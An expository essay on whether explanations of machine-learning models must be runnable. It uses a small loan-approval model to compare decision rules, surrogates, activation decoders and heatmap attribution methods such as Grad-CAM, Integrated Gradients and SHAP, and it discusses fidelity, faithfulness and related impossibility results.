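# Must an explanation of a learned model be runnable? Heatmaps, surrogate models and trained decoders compared

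## What does it mean for an explanation to run?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from hand-written rules. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) describes the standard case, in which the model is a function from a list of features to a target, and training fits that function to examples with known answers. The features might be an applicant's income and debts, with "approve" as a target, or the pixels of a photograph, with "cat" as a target. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, training adjusts a large set of numbers called weights.

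Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute exactly what the network will output, but that does not make the weights an explanation, at least for a person. Burkart and Huber point out that these parameters are often abstract and disconnected from the real world. According to Molnar's book chapter *Methods Overview*, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no human could follow from input to output. Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists, too, often cannot tell why a system responded to an input as it did.

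An explanation of a learned model (the target model) is a smaller or more familiar object that stands in for that model in some respect. It may be a picture, a rule, a short program or a sentence. A computer can apply a rule like "approve everyone with a guarantor" to a thousand loan applications and count how often the rule disagrees with the target model, but it can't apply a picture that way. The dispute is over how much this difference matters, and in particular whether an explanation must be runnable before anyone can check it, or before it counts as an explanation at all.

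Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as the rejection of a particular loan application, an example from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). A global explanation covers the whole model, which the same paper suggests matters more when the goal is scientific understanding or detecting bias. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines global interpretability as being able to follow the entire reasoning to every possible outcome. Molnar's chapter uses "global" less strictly, for methods that describe how features affect predictions on average.

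### A loan model with eight possible inputs

A loan-approval model with three yes/no features is small enough to print in full. The features are high income (I), low debt (L) and guarantor (G), meaning someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. The model approves the loan when (I and L) or G is true.

| High income (I) | Low debt (L) | Guarantor (G) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
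| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

Five of the eight rows end in approval. Only the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0 gets a loan without a guarantor.

Suppose the bank built this model as a tiny network. One internal unit adds I and L and switches on when the sum passes 1.5. The output unit adds that unit's value to G and approves when the total passes 0.5. The internal unit's value is an activation, a number that the network computes on the way to its output. For this applicant, it is 1. Even in a network this small, the weights are a poor guide to the rule. If the bank multiplied I by 2.7 and L by 3.4 and moved the first threshold to 4.1, every row of the table would stay the same.

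A heatmap colours each part of the input by how much it supposedly mattered. For this applicant, it would shade income and debt and leave the guarantor pale. A distilled rule comes from a simpler model trained to imitate the target model's outputs. It might be "(I and L) or G" or, if the bank wants something shorter, "approve if there is a guarantor". A local rule would cover only cases like this one: "if income is high and debt is low, approve with or without a guarantor". A decoder is a second model that turns activations into words. It might produce "income is sufficient for the debt" from the internal unit.

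The choice between a local and a global explanation matters for this applicant. Averaged over the eight rows, a guarantor raises the approval rate from one in four to four in four, while high income raises it only from two in four to three in four. A global ranking therefore puts the guarantor first, but this applicant has none. The short distilled rule has the same problem, since it matches the model on every row except this applicant's.

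### Four senses of "executable"

Papers apply the word "executable" to quite different objects. They differ in what else has to be present before a prediction comes out.

A decision rule runs on its own. Given an applicant's three answers, it returns "approve" or "reject", and a clerk working by hand gets the same result as a computer. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, calls such explanations function-based and notes that they typically yield a prediction that can be compared with the target model's. Decision trees are also function-based, since every path from the root to a leaf amounts to an if-then rule. The local rule also runs on its own, but it returns "approve" only for the two rows with I=1 and L=1 and returns nothing for the other six.

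Other explanations run only inside the model they explain. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write short Python programs that imitate attention heads, the components of a language model that compute how strongly each piece of a text draws on the others. Each program takes a sentence and returns a grid of these strengths, but it can't predict the next word on its own. To see how a program would affect the model's output, the researchers replaced the original head's grid with the program's and ran the rest of the network. In the loan model, the equivalent would be a line of code that computes "I and L" in place of the internal unit. That line is exactly right, but its 1 or 0 is only an intermediate result, and the output unit is still needed to finish the computation.

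Explanations in ordinary language need an interpreter, either a person or another model. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses "executable explanation" in the broadest sense, for the reasoning steps that a language model writes out for a problem. Yang tests these steps by giving them, without the problem, to a second language model equipped with arithmetic solvers and rule-matchers, and counts the explanation as trustworthy if this verifier reaches the correct answer. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the steps, the verifier recovered on average 98.1% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had got right on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It recovered 38.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require outside facts that the steps do not contain.

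Having a verifier follow an explanation's steps differs from running a rule, because the verifier has to interpret the steps and another verifier might get a different result. More seriously, the explanation succeeds only if the verifier reaches the correct answer, whatever the target model answered. If the model had made a mistake, an accurate account of that mistake would lead the verifier to the wrong answer and be counted as a failure.

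Decoders also need an interpreter. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two models. One turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The text scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. But the text computes nothing until the second model (or a researcher) reads it, and the second model then returns an activation rather than an output.

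Here, a decoder is any second model trained to turn a target model's activations into words or into predictions of its behaviour. The word is common in interpretability research. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model that reads a short list of concepts, compressed from activations, and answers questions about the target model. *LatentQA* uses "decoder LLM" for a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about activations. The phrase "distilled decoder" also turns up in this debate, as a loose name for the same thing, but it is not a settled technical term. In speech recognition, engineers who distil a decoder shrink the half of a transcription model that writes out the text, which is unrelated to explanation. A distilled model, by contrast, imitates another model's outputs and needs no access to its activations.

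A heatmap does not run. Its colours represent a list of feature attributions, one number per input feature, and Subhash and colleagues observe that such a list does not in itself provide a way to predict an output from an input. The common workaround is to keep the features that the list marks as important, reset the others to some baseline value, and feed the result to the target model. For the applicant above, that means keeping I and L and leaving G at 0. The loan model then returns "approve", so the prediction comes from the loan model rather than from the heatmap.

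The border between explanations that run and those that don't is not perfectly sharp. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one case and reports each feature's effect in that model. Subhash and colleagues class such local surrogates as function-based, while Molnar's chapter lists LIME among the attribution methods. Both classifications are reasonable, because the fitted model can be run but a bar chart of its coefficients can't, without the constant term or the range of cases where the model applies.

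An explanation that doesn't run can still be checked. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) counts a claim about a model as verifiable if there is a method, acceptable to the intended audience, for determining whether the claim is accurate. One such method for the heatmap is to change the shaded features and see whether the model's decision changes. Changing the applicant's debt to high or their income to low, each alone, makes the model reject the application.

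Here, an explanation is runnable if it takes an input and returns a definite prediction of the target model's output, without relying on the reader's judgement. The loan rule is runnable. An attention program is runnable only together with the network around it. Steps written in prose are runnable only if a fixed model interprets them and counts as part of the explanation, and that model may be as hard to read as the target.

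### Fidelity, simulatability and faithfulness

Fidelity is the easiest of these to compute. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it as the share of a stated set of examples on which the explanation and the black box agree. "Approve if there is a guarantor" scores 7/8, or 87.5%, on the full table. The score depends heavily on the choice of set. The same paper also defines a version that weights examples by their probability. The short rule fails only on I=1, L=1, G=0, so its weighted fidelity is one minus the share of such applicants. At a bank where they make up six in ten, it drops to 40%. Guidotti and colleagues describe fidelity as accuracy with the black box as the oracle, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity even if the bank loses money on every loan.

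In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, Lipton argued, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed similar tests for explanations. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and have to work out which change to the input would produce a different one. In this report, simulatability means how well someone who has the explanation can predict the target model's outputs. A more faithful explanation can be less simulatable. The formula G + IL − GIL has perfect fidelity because it equals 1 on the five approvals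 and 0 on the three rejections, but a clerk who struggles with algebra would probably predict more rows correctly from the flawed rule about guarantors.

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the target model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation, and believes the model works that way. In a milder case, "Approved because income is high" would satisfy many loan officers, yet the loan model rejects a high-income applicant with high debt and no guarantor. This explanation could still pass on some measures. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) defines "decision fidelity" by whether the correct decision follows from the input and the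 explanation, and notes that a high score does not require the explanation to contain all the relevant features.

An explanation can also be entirely false and still make a model easy to predict. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users perform better with it but learn nothing true about the model's reasoning. Similarly, a heatmap for the loan model could shade random features green for approvals and red for rejections, and anyone could predict all eight outputs from the colour alone. Conversely, a true explanation can be too incomplete to predict every output. "A guarantor is enough on its own" is true of the loan model, but it settles only four of the eight rows.

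Perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose an explanation of the bank's network is "the model checks for high income or a guarantor, then checks for low debt or a guarantor, and approves if both checks pass." This gives the right output on every row, because (I or G) and (L or G) is logically equivalent to (I and L) or G. But the network has no unit for either check. It has a unit for "I and L", and if an engineer forces that unit to 0, the network rejects the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0. The two-check explanation gives no reason to expect that rejection. Jacovi and Goldberg note that using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two-check explanation is a counterexample to that assumption. A difference in outputs still shows that an explanation is not true of the model on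 the inputs where they differ.

Papers do not always use these terms as defined above. Subhash and colleagues treat faithfulness and fidelity as one property. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), fidelity means agreement with the mechanisms that the model used, which is closer to our definition of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness through simulatability, using how much explanations improve another model's predictions of behaviour. Readers therefore need to know which quantity a score measures before they can interpret it.

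Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. They argue that an explanation that approximates a model loses information, so its output must differ from the model's on some inputs. (The loan model avoids this problem only because its exact rule is short enough to read.) They propose instead to judge how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of the inputs. By that standard, the short rule about guarantors is partly faithful. It gives the right output for every applicant who has a guarantor, and among those without one it fails only where income is high and debt is low.

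## Why require an explanation to run, and why not?

Most researchers who favour runnable explanations recommend them without claiming that they are the only valid kind. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), who had also developed LIME, made an early case for them in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*. They had come to think that no single form of explanation suits every user and every model. Some behaviour fits a decision tree, while other behaviour fits a list of rules or a weighted sum. A program can express any of these, or a mixture, in a notation that many people can already read.

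Their method starts from one input x. It generates random variations of x, records what the black box f does with each, and searches for the program p that minimises

loss(f, p, Z, Π) + Ω(p)

Here Z is the set of variations, and Π gives more weight to those that resemble x. The loss measures how badly p matches f on them, and Ω penalises complicated programs. In the prototype, Ω was zero for a program with fewer than eight nodes (counting each feature, constant and operator as a node) and infinite for anything longer. This allows the loan rule "(I and L) or G", which has five nodes, but excludes the equivalent formula G + IL − GIL, which has eleven. The penalty therefore depends on how a rule is written as well as on what it computes.

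Singh and colleagues tried this on census and hospital data. For a decision tree that predicted hospital readmission, the generated program was almost correct, except that it assumed the patient was alive. Anyone could find that mistake by running the tree and the program on the record of a patient who had died. The researchers left it to future user studies to test whether such programs help people understand a model better.

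However, the argument from generality gives no reason to reject a true statement about the model just because the statement isn't a function. Programs can express trees, rule lists and weighted sums, but all of these already take an input and return an output. The argument therefore only supports preferring programs to other runnable forms.

### An algorithm and an input value

Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, goes further and makes an algorithm part of the definition. The first example is a clerk who refuses a customer a loan. The customer needs to know the rule to check that it is the same for everyone and to improve the application.

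Dowek defines an explanation as a pair, an algorithm and an input value for it, and illustrates this with arithmetic. Long multiplication proves that 12345679 × 36 = 444444444, but the row of fours still looks like a coincidence. A better proof first shows that 12345679 × 9 = 111111111. Multiplying both sides by any digit n then gives a row of nine n's, and the original product is the case n = 4. This proof explains the result because it establishes something general and then applies it. In the tradition of the logicians Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, a proof that something holds for every x is an algorithm that turns any particular x into a proof for that x. In this example, the general proof is the algorithm and 4 is the input.

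Dowek's clerk explains that the bank rejects all applications without a guarantor. That rule is false for the loan model, which approves the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0. The rule "The bank rejects every application with high debt and no guarantor" is true, and it meets Dowek's definition when combined with the answers of an applicant it covers. This rule returns nothing for six of the eight rows, but the definition only requires the algorithm to work on inputs that satisfy its condition, not on every input.

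In another respect it lets in too much, as Dowek points out. A weather-forecasting program together with today's sensor readings is an algorithm with an input value. If it forecasts 19°C in Tokyo tomorrow, the pair should explain the forecast, yet nobody can trace the computation and say why the answer is 19 and not 18. Dowek's repair is to require that the program be small and fast, which makes explanation a matter of degree. As one possible cut-off, Dowek suggests that the program and its input should together be shorter than the statement they explain. This works for long rows of repeated digits. It works badly for loans, because the decision is a single bit and almost any rule takes more space than that. (How short a complete rule can be for a large model is a separate problem, with its own theory.)

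### What running adds, and a claim that does without it

The main argument for requiring an explanation to run is that it then gives a definite prediction for every input. Any input could therefore show that the explanation is wrong, and a machine can do the checking.

The loan table illustrates this. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in its output column, and the rule "(I and L) or G" fits exactly one of them. "Approve if there is a guarantor" also fits exactly one, but it is the wrong one, and a single application is enough to show that. Until someone specifies what "mattered" means in "income mattered a lot", it is hard to say which of the 256 columns that explanation rules out, and a defender can probably reconcile it with most of them.

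But an explanation can be precise without being runnable. One example is the statement "higher income never turns an approval into a rejection". Four pairs of applicants differ only in income, one pair for each combination of debt and guarantor. The statement is true because in no pair does the model approve the applicant with the lower income and reject the other. It still does not predict the decision on any single application, since a model that approves everybody and a model that rejects everybody would both satisfy it.

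The statement also excludes 175 of the 256 possible columns. Each of the four pairs has four possible combinations of outputs, and the statement forbids one of them, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 columns. "A guarantor is enough on its own" fixes four rows and excludes 240 columns. A complete rule excludes 255. These claims differ in degree, and all three can fail a test. If people want an explanation to run so that they can check it, then it doesn't need to run.

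A computer can check whether the decisions on two applicants are consistent with the statement about income, so a defender of the requirement might answer that the statement does run, in a way. But this changes the requirement, because a test of the explanation now has to run, and the explanation itself no longer has to produce the model's output.

### Hypotheses with evidence

Merry, Riddle and Warren take roughly this position in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. For them, an explanation is a hypothesis (a claim about what some part of the model does) and evidence that it is accurate. The evidence may be a mathematical derivation, an experiment, a logical inference or a computation, if the intended audience accepts the method. One of their examples is the claim that part of a model produces a U-shaped risk curve over age, with its minimum at 50. The evidence is that the curve's slope is zero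 at 50 and its second derivative is positive. A patient can understand the claim and a statistician can check the calculus, but neither can calculate anyone's risk from the claim alone.

On this account, a list of feature attributions can be evidence for an explanation but is not one itself, because it contains no claim about the model's behaviour. The heatmap that shades income and debt becomes part of an explanation when somebody adds "this applicant would have lost the loan if either had been different". Both camps therefore reject the heatmap alone as an explanation. Those who require an explanation to run object that it returns no prediction, while Merry, Riddle and Warren object that it contains no hypothesis to verify.

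They also propose a test for whole models, which requires a verified hypothesis for every part and for every way the parts combine. They did this for PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The explanation has twelve hypotheses about individual predictors (for example, that each extra year of age raises risk by about 7–8%), four about groups of predictors and one about the total. They argue that passing the test is sufficient, but not necessary, for a model to be explainable.

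Two hypotheses are enough to explain the loan network. The internal unit switches on only when income is high and debt is low, and the output unit approves when that unit is on or there is a guarantor. Together they give the complete rule, so this full set of precise hypotheses is runnable. Other sets won't always be runnable. For example, "U-shaped" can accurately describe part of a model, but a reader given only descriptions like that couldn't calculate the model's numerical output.

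Relying on the audience's judgement is a weak point because people can accept poor evidence. The paper even counts readers' acceptance of the PREDICT case study as evidence that the framework works. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* sets a stricter standard for evidence. It argues that an explanation of an AI model needs testable consequences, because science does not treat expert judgement as the final arbiter. An explanation can meet this standard without being runnable, as the income statement easily does.

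A better argument for requiring an explanation to run is that its predictions can be checked. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. They suggest checking for consistency instead. Different methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, and each method should treat similar cases alike and different cases differently. They concede that methods can agree and all be wrong. Predicting the model's output largely avoids this problem, because anyone who can query the model can get the right answer. But this checks only outputs, and a rule can predict every decision without being faithful to how the model makes it.

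### Answering a declared set of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a requirement that sits between these positions. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model whose job is to answer questions about the target model. These "causal queries" can be about ordinary outputs, or about what would happen if someone intervened, for example by forcing an activation to a chosen value. Before explaining anything, a researcher has to settle three things:

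- a space of queries, with a distribution μ that determines how much each one counts
- a set ℰ of admissible explanations, such as rules, circuits or weighted sums
- a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth

Each explanation e then has an answer map Sₑ, which takes a query q and returns an answer. If q(C) is the true answer for the system C, the explanation's risk is its average error:

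risk(e) = 𝔼[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ

If even the best explanation in ℰ has high risk, the researcher has chosen the wrong kind of explanation. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in ℰ has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

Suppose the queries are the eight loan applications, equally weighted, and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. The short guarantor rule then has a risk of 1/8, which is one minus its fidelity. Now suppose the queries are instead the four income comparisons, which test whether a higher income would turn an approval into a rejection. The income statement gives the answer "no" to all four and has a risk of zero, so in this weaker sense it does run, even though it predicts no decision. But if ℰ contains all 256 possible columns, 81 of them give the same four answers, so the task is far from identifiable.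 With the eight applications as queries, only one column matches all the answers.

Queries about interventions are an even stricter test. The two-check explanation, (I or G) and (L or G), gives the right answer for all eight applications but fails once the queries include forcing the internal unit to 0. Hayes and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a much larger model by replacing an attention head with a program and running the rest of the network.

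A preference for simplicity can't always decide between explanations that reproduce the same outputs. The paper's example is a model that copies its one input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, as does a circuit with only B, and the two are equally small. Forcing A to 1 makes the real model output 1 whatever the input, but the B-only circuit still outputs 0 when the input is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that contains both nodes.

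*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses at the time made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, they found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. According to the paper, explanations of AI have a similar problem. Feature attribution and several methods that examine a network's internals can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

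One of its experiments used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But they were not significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

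This is a problem for anyone who hopes that requiring explanations to run will guard against false ones. The probes in these experiments ran and were accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT's training had produced what they found. The suggested safeguard is to apply the same method to randomised networks and compare the scores. Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach the conventional 5% significance level, if the trained network scores higher than all of them.

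Requiring an explanation to answer a chosen set of queries seems more reasonable than requiring a prediction for every input, but it is also easier to satisfy, because the framework lets researchers pick queries that a favourite explanation happens to answer well. The paper acknowledges this and asks only that researchers report their choice. It also excludes studies of what people understand, which is what Dowek's customer cares about.

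### Must an explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes a different argument against runnable explanations. Rudin objects to fitting a second model to imitate a black box and calling the second model an explanation. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because if one were completely faithful to the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are affected cannot trust it on any of them.

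Rudin concludes that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that people can read in the first place. In support, Rudin cites a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that is widely used in US courts and needs more than 130 factors.

The loan model has an exact rule, so the bank could reasonably retire its network and use the rule instead. The rule would still explain the decisions the network made last year. An applicant the network rejected can use the rule to find out which answers would have led to an approval. The bank also wouldn't know that it could retire the network until someone had found the rule and checked it.

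The claim that an imperfect explanation must be wrong somewhere holds only for explanations that make a prediction for every input. "A guarantor is enough on its own" makes no prediction for half the table and is true without exception, as is the statement about income. A runnable rule can avoid errors in the same way, by returning nothing outside the cases it covers. Rudin's dilemma therefore counts more heavily against requiring complete runnable explanations than against explanation in general, because a short rule that must answer for every input will make mistakes when the model is too complicated for any short rule to match.

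Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies differently, arguing that scientists have not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. They routinely use idealisations, which are theories and models that they distort on purpose. Physics students, for example, learn a lot from frictionless planes. This is a good answer to the idea that a false model can never explain, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about the 10%. A physicist knows roughly when ignoring friction will cause trouble, but the user of a surrogate with 90% agreement often has no such knowledge and would need a description of where the errors fall.

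Rudin also objects that a surrogate can predict accurately while using different features from the original model. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate the model quite well, and its explanation would be "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

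Being able to run the surrogate makes this error possible to find, but only if someone runs the right test. Changing a defendant's race while keeping age and criminal history fixed changes the surrogate's prediction but not the original's. A score computed on real defendants could miss this entirely. The tester has to think of the right made-up inputs and needs permission to run the original on them, which the owner of a proprietary system may refuse. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", which is a fair description of a surrogate that has been tested only on real cases.

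### An exact copy

Being runnable is not enough to make something a good explanation. If it were, the best explanation of the bank's network would be a second copy of it. The copy returns a definite prediction for any application, and that prediction always matches the network's output. It has the same internal unit and reacts the same way when an engineer forces that unit to 0. Its risk is zero for every query anyone could declare. Yet a rejected applicant who asks for a reason learns nothing about why the network rejected them by watching the copy print "reject" too.

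The proposals for runnable explanations all include a condition on size, which excludes copies of large models. Singh and colleagues penalise long programs, Dowek requires small and fast ones, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes surrogates as simpler than the systems they explain. Schuster and Boge describe the underlying trade-off. A complete description of the model is the most faithful explanation but is too complex to grasp, so the aim is to minimise a weighted sum of the explanation's error and its size, as in the formula for choosing a program. The weights depend on the purpose, since a researcher debugging a model needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

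Limiting an explanation's size isn't enough. The bank's network is so small that a copy of it would pass any sensible limit, but the copy would still give the applicant no reason if its inner workings stayed hidden.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a model's contents can explain its output, however large the model is. They rely on an older account from the philosophy of science, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The grade can be deduced from the network's architecture, all of its weights and the numbers that encode the image. They agree that this explanation is extremely hard to understand, but they regard understanding as a separate matter. In their view, complicating an explanation can make it worse, but it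 remains an explanation, and interpreting a model means replacing one explanation of it with a more understandable one.

They have a point about the loan network. High income and low debt add up to 2, which is more than 1.5, so the internal unit switches on. Its value of 1 is more than 0.5, so the network approves the loan. This is a good explanation, and it consists only of the network's own arithmetic. For the mammogram network, the same kind of explanation would be far too long to read. Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network's configuration counts as a law, and they note that the proposal has little to do with how researchers explain models.

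The dispute is partly about what "explanation" means, and the requirement that an explanation run is inadequate on either meaning. If an explanation has to give someone understanding, running is not sufficient, because a copy of the network runs without making the network any easier to understand. If it doesn't have to, every network is already its own runnable explanation, and the requirement excludes nothing that anyone was worried about.

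Making the runnable object readable helps, but only up to a point. Merry, Riddle and Warren consider a linear regression with 10,000 features. Each coefficient is easy to read, and "all 10,000 features combine additively" accurately describes how the model works, but they call this explanation "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous". *No silver bullet* argues that even models considered interpretable, such as decision trees, need explaining. Suppose the bank replaced its network with a tree that asks about income, then debt, then, where it still matters, a guarantor. An applicant with high income, high debt and a guarantor would be approved after three answers. Any clerk could run that tree by hand, but two of the three answers are irrelevant because the guarantor alone was enough for approval.

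## What does a heatmap let a reader predict?

A clerk can follow a decision tree to the right answer without learning which of the applicant's details mattered. Heatmaps are meant to show this. It is less clear whether they also let a reader predict the model's output for a different input, which depends partly on how the heatmap's values are computed.

### From a score to a picture

The simplest method uses the gradient of a class score, the number an image classifier computes for a class such as "cat". The gradient has one number for each colour channel of each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that channel's value alone changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network, using the same calculus as training, produces all of these numbers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) dropped the signs, kept the largest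 number among each pixel's colour channels, and displayed it as brightness.

The bank's network has hard switches, so a small change to income, debt or guarantor, such as lowering income from 1 to 0.99, doesn't change its output. A heatmap made from the network's own gradient would therefore be blank. The equivalent formula G + IL − GIL is smooth. Its rates of change are L − GL for income, I − GI for low debt and 1 − IL for the guarantor. For the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0, these are 1, 1 and 0, which gives the heatmap described earlier.

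Pixel gradients tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked further inside the network instead. The later layers of an image classifier contain feature maps, which are coarse grids of activations that record where in the image some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to each of the Z cells of feature map Aᵏ and averages these gradients into a single weight:

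αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds the feature maps together, using these weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For the networks in Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid with a total in each cell, and software stretches the grid over the photograph. They removed the negative totals because those cells probably belong to other classes, so a Grad-CAM picture for "cat" leaves out whatever counted against "cat".

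Gradients have another weakness. Once a photograph is obviously of a cat, small changes may barely move the score, even in the pixels that made it obvious. Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline input x̄, such as an all-black image, and moving in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

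With a baseline of three zeros, the heatmap for the smooth loan formula gives income and low debt 1/2 each and the guarantor 0. If the baseline is instead an applicant with only a guarantor, the values become 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. The guarantor is now the most strongly coloured feature, although the model and the applicant are the same.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is the best-known method for computing them for learned models. Suppose somebody knows nothing about the applicant except that all eight rows are equally likely, so the expected output is 5/8. They then learn the three features one at a time, each time averaging the output over the rows that are still possible. Learning about the high income first raises this average from 5/8 to 3/4. Learning about it last, after the low debt and the missing guarantor, raises it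 from 1/2 to 1. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from learning it, taken over all six orders, which comes to 7/24 for the high income, 7/24 for the low debt and −5/24 for the missing guarantor.

The three values add up to 3/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 5/8. The guarantor value is negative because applicants without a guarantor do worse on average. A reader could easily take the minus sign to mean that this applicant would benefit from finding one, but it would make no difference to the output.

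### Two models with the same heatmap

Suppose a second bank uses a model that gives each applicant a score and approves anyone above 0.5.

| I | L | G | Loan model | Second model's score | Second model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | −2 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | −1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | 1 | approve |
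| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | 1 | approve |

The second model's average score is also 5/8. It also outputs 1 for the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0, and its Shapley values are again 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24, so the two heatmaps would be identical. But if this applicant's income fell and nothing else changed, the loan model would refuse the loan and the second model would still approve it.

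Averaging over orders hides the difference. In the second model, learning about income first raises the average by 5/8, and learning about it last changes nothing. In the loan model, these two effects are 1/8 and 1/2. An applicant worried about losing income needs to know the effect of learning it last, which nobody can recover from the 7/24. The loan model also approves anyone with a guarantor, whereas the second model approves anyone with high income or low debt, and a guarantor never changes its decision.

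### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions Φⱼ always add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over the baseline:

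Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − 𝔼[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

A method is linear if, for every model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

They treat reading a heatmap as a statistical test. The user picks a feature, such as income, and a range of values around the applicant's own. There are two candidate behaviours on that range, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. The test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the first candidate. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the first candidate when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Both figures are for the least favourable model that behaves as described. Someone who ignores the heatmap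 and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for each. The theorem is that no test based on complete and linear attributions can beat this trade-off:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof starts with a model whose score depends on income alone. Linearity and completeness then require income's attribution to equal the score at x minus the average score over the baseline. Suppose two such models both score 0.6 at x, but near x one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Since the baseline includes incomes far from x, we can adjust each model's scores at those incomes until its average over the baseline is 0.4. Both models then give income an attribution of +0.2. A test that uses only the attributions must return a positive result with the same probability r for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity is at most r.

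The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values, so it does not cover the two loan models, which illustrate the problem. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent ones. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions do show how the model behaves.

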